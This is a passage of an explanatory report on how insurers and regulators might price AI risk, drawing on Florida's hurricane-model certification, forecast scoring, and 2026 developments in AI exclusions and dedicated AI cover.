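Florida formally sets how long a hurricane risk model stays valid. *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, partly to resolve disagreements among actuaries. The commission issues new standards every two years, most recently in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025).

The commission's experts spent four days reviewing RMS's Version 25 on site in March 2025, according to their *Professional Team Report* (2025). Mixides (2025), in *Moody’s releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*, reports that the commission certified Version 25 on 12 June 2025 for use in residential rate filings. The certificate lasts almost 29 months. When it expires, the newest storms in the data, from the 2024 season, will be about three years old.

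Smaller changes go through a separate procedure. Eight days after the certification, Moody's asked the commission to accept an update to the software platform that runs the model (commission letter, 2025). Firms can keep up with this system for decades. Cotality (2025), for example, announced its 20th consecutive certification since 1997.

A two-year cycle is reasonable for a hazard that changes slowly, though some modellers now consider it too long. Intelligent Insurer's *AI drives 'paradigm shift' in catastrophe modelling* (2026) reports a warning from Karen Clark & Company that even two-year-old catastrophe models risk falling behind changes in the climate. The firm has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells newer models.

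For AI, a certificate that lasted as long as Version 25's would be useless if it covered the numbers. If task length keeps doubling every four months, it would increase more than a hundredfold before the certificate expired. A regulator could instead certify the procedure: which tests the analyst runs, how the analyst combines the factors and what makes the estimate expire. The analyst could then enter new data after each release without waiting for another full review, and the regulator could check afterwards that the analyst had followed the procedure.

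### Scoring and reviewing an estimate

An estimate can be scored fairly only if the analyst writes it down, with its range, before the period begins. The score should also reward an honest range, as the logarithmic score does. This is the natural logarithm of the probability the analyst gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose one analyst says the rate is exactly 88 a year, so the count varies only by chance, and another puts the rate between 35 and 220.

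| Incidents that occur | Score for exactly 88 | Score for 35 to 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| 160 | −27 | −6.0 |

The analyst who gave a single rate scores 1.6 points better if that rate is right, but 21 points worse if the count is 160. Over several generations, false precision would make that analyst's score much worse.

One total per generation is too little evidence to judge an analyst by, as the forecasts for the 2006–2010 hurricane seasons showed. Scoring each input separately gives more evidence. Suppose the year ends with 180 incidents, about twice the central estimate of 88, and the firms tripled their tasks instead of doubling them as forecast. The error in exposure explains a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for errors in the capability and safeguards estimates. The insurer could have found the exposure error within months by counting tasks.

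The analyst should also compare each estimate with a simple rule, such as the old rate per task multiplied by the new number of tasks, which gives 80 here. If the full estimate is no more accurate than the rule over several generations, the extra factors add work without improving the forecast.

A reviewer, such as a regulator or a board member, should ask to see:

- the dated estimate and its range, along with earlier estimates that turned out to be wrong
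- the source of each factor, and whether it rests on data or on someone's judgement
- the AI model version, access conditions and computing budget behind each test result
- the results with each factor at either end of its range, and with the factors moving together
- the events the analyst left out, and those with a guessed rate
- the conditions that end the estimate, and the name of the person who checks them

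The last item is easy to neglect, but an expiry rule has no effect if the person who learns about a new release does not know the estimate depends on it.

### What insurers did in 2026

Most insurers had not priced AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that don't mention AI but may have to cover the losses it causes.

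Many insurers responded by preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026 ISO, a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording, released exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims of injury and damage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

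*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. This figure does not show how many customers have lost cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without ever applying it. Regulators have done little to slow the spread of exclusions. They have approved more than 80% of these forms, according to Trout and colleagues. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to develop a market for AI cover.

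Broad exclusions may also be hard to apply. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer explained that AI is often impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. The objection is sound, even though brokers earn money by arranging cover. If a wall collapses after an engineer relied on a report partly written by an AI model, the insurer and the customer could spend years arguing about whether the loss "arose" from AI.

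A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re emphasises AI models whose performance declines, Armilla false outputs, and Coalition deepfakes (realistic faked video or audio). Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material named it. They treat their count as an upper limit because the contracts may pay for less than that material suggests.

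The choice of AI cover has since grown. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September. In November, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a new Cowbell policy for small and medium-sized firms. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover, while American ones concentrate on exclusions. As recently as August, American firms that lost AI cover could not replace it with an "admitted" product, one from an insurer licensed and regulated by their state, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

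Trout and colleagues report that the policies on sale pay at most $50 million, which is a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users will need. A low limit makes sense when the range of estimated losses is wide. In the worked example, claims could cost from $1.2 million to $16 million a year. An insurer that caps its total payments at $8 million a year halves its worst case without knowing the rate, but its customers have to bear any losses above the cap.

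### Whether insurers can price AI losses yet

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover and expanding it as they learn the cost from claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the claims will always come from earlier systems. They propose that insurers instead set prices by testing each customer's system and directly measuring how much the customer uses it. Insurers would repeat the tests frequently, for example every quarter, and raise the premium or refuse renewal if the customer did not fix the faults the insurer found.

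In support, Trout and colleagues point out that insurers estimated the risk of nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s, using very little data but extensive inspections by engineers. This is good evidence that insurers can price a risk without many claims, but it is weaker evidence for AI because an inspection of a reactor stays relevant for much longer. They put the cycle of development and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. Tests can also miss a serious fault, as Anthropic's did before it released Mythos 5. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and maintains a standard for testing AI agents, so the company would benefit if insurers adopted this approach.

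The case for starting narrow is stronger than Trout and colleagues allow, at least for common losses. In the worked example, one month of incidents outweighed all the earlier evidence. But the insurer has to collect incident reports as they happen, because the AI model may be out of use before a lawsuit settles. Insurers could learn little from settled claims so far. Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date".

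Experience with cyber insurance may help less than insurers expect. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them. Strong passwords and prompt software updates, which can earn a customer a discount, are therefore weak evidence of whether its AI model will give harmful advice. Cyber insurers' results suggest that some of them learned to choose customers well. Trout and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst 25% of insurers, in claims as a percentage of premiums, widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020 as ransomware spread. But ranking insurers by their results would produce a gap even if they differed only in luck.

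Some researchers doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that this is difficult but argues that even a crude price would make developers take account of future catastrophes that they now have reasons to play down. A developer charged more for each risky activity would do less of it, even if the insurer could not reward extra care. This works only if the price is roughly right. A price that was wrong by a factor of ten would either discourage useful work or make a dangerous activity look safe.

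Insurers may have to learn about large losses by paying for them. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that existing policies will probably absorb a few large losses before AI becomes a separate class of insurance. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover beyond about $50 billion, and they look to governments to provide most of the cover above that level. A government would still need an estimate to decide what to charge developers for that cover, and it would have no more claims to learn from than insurers do.
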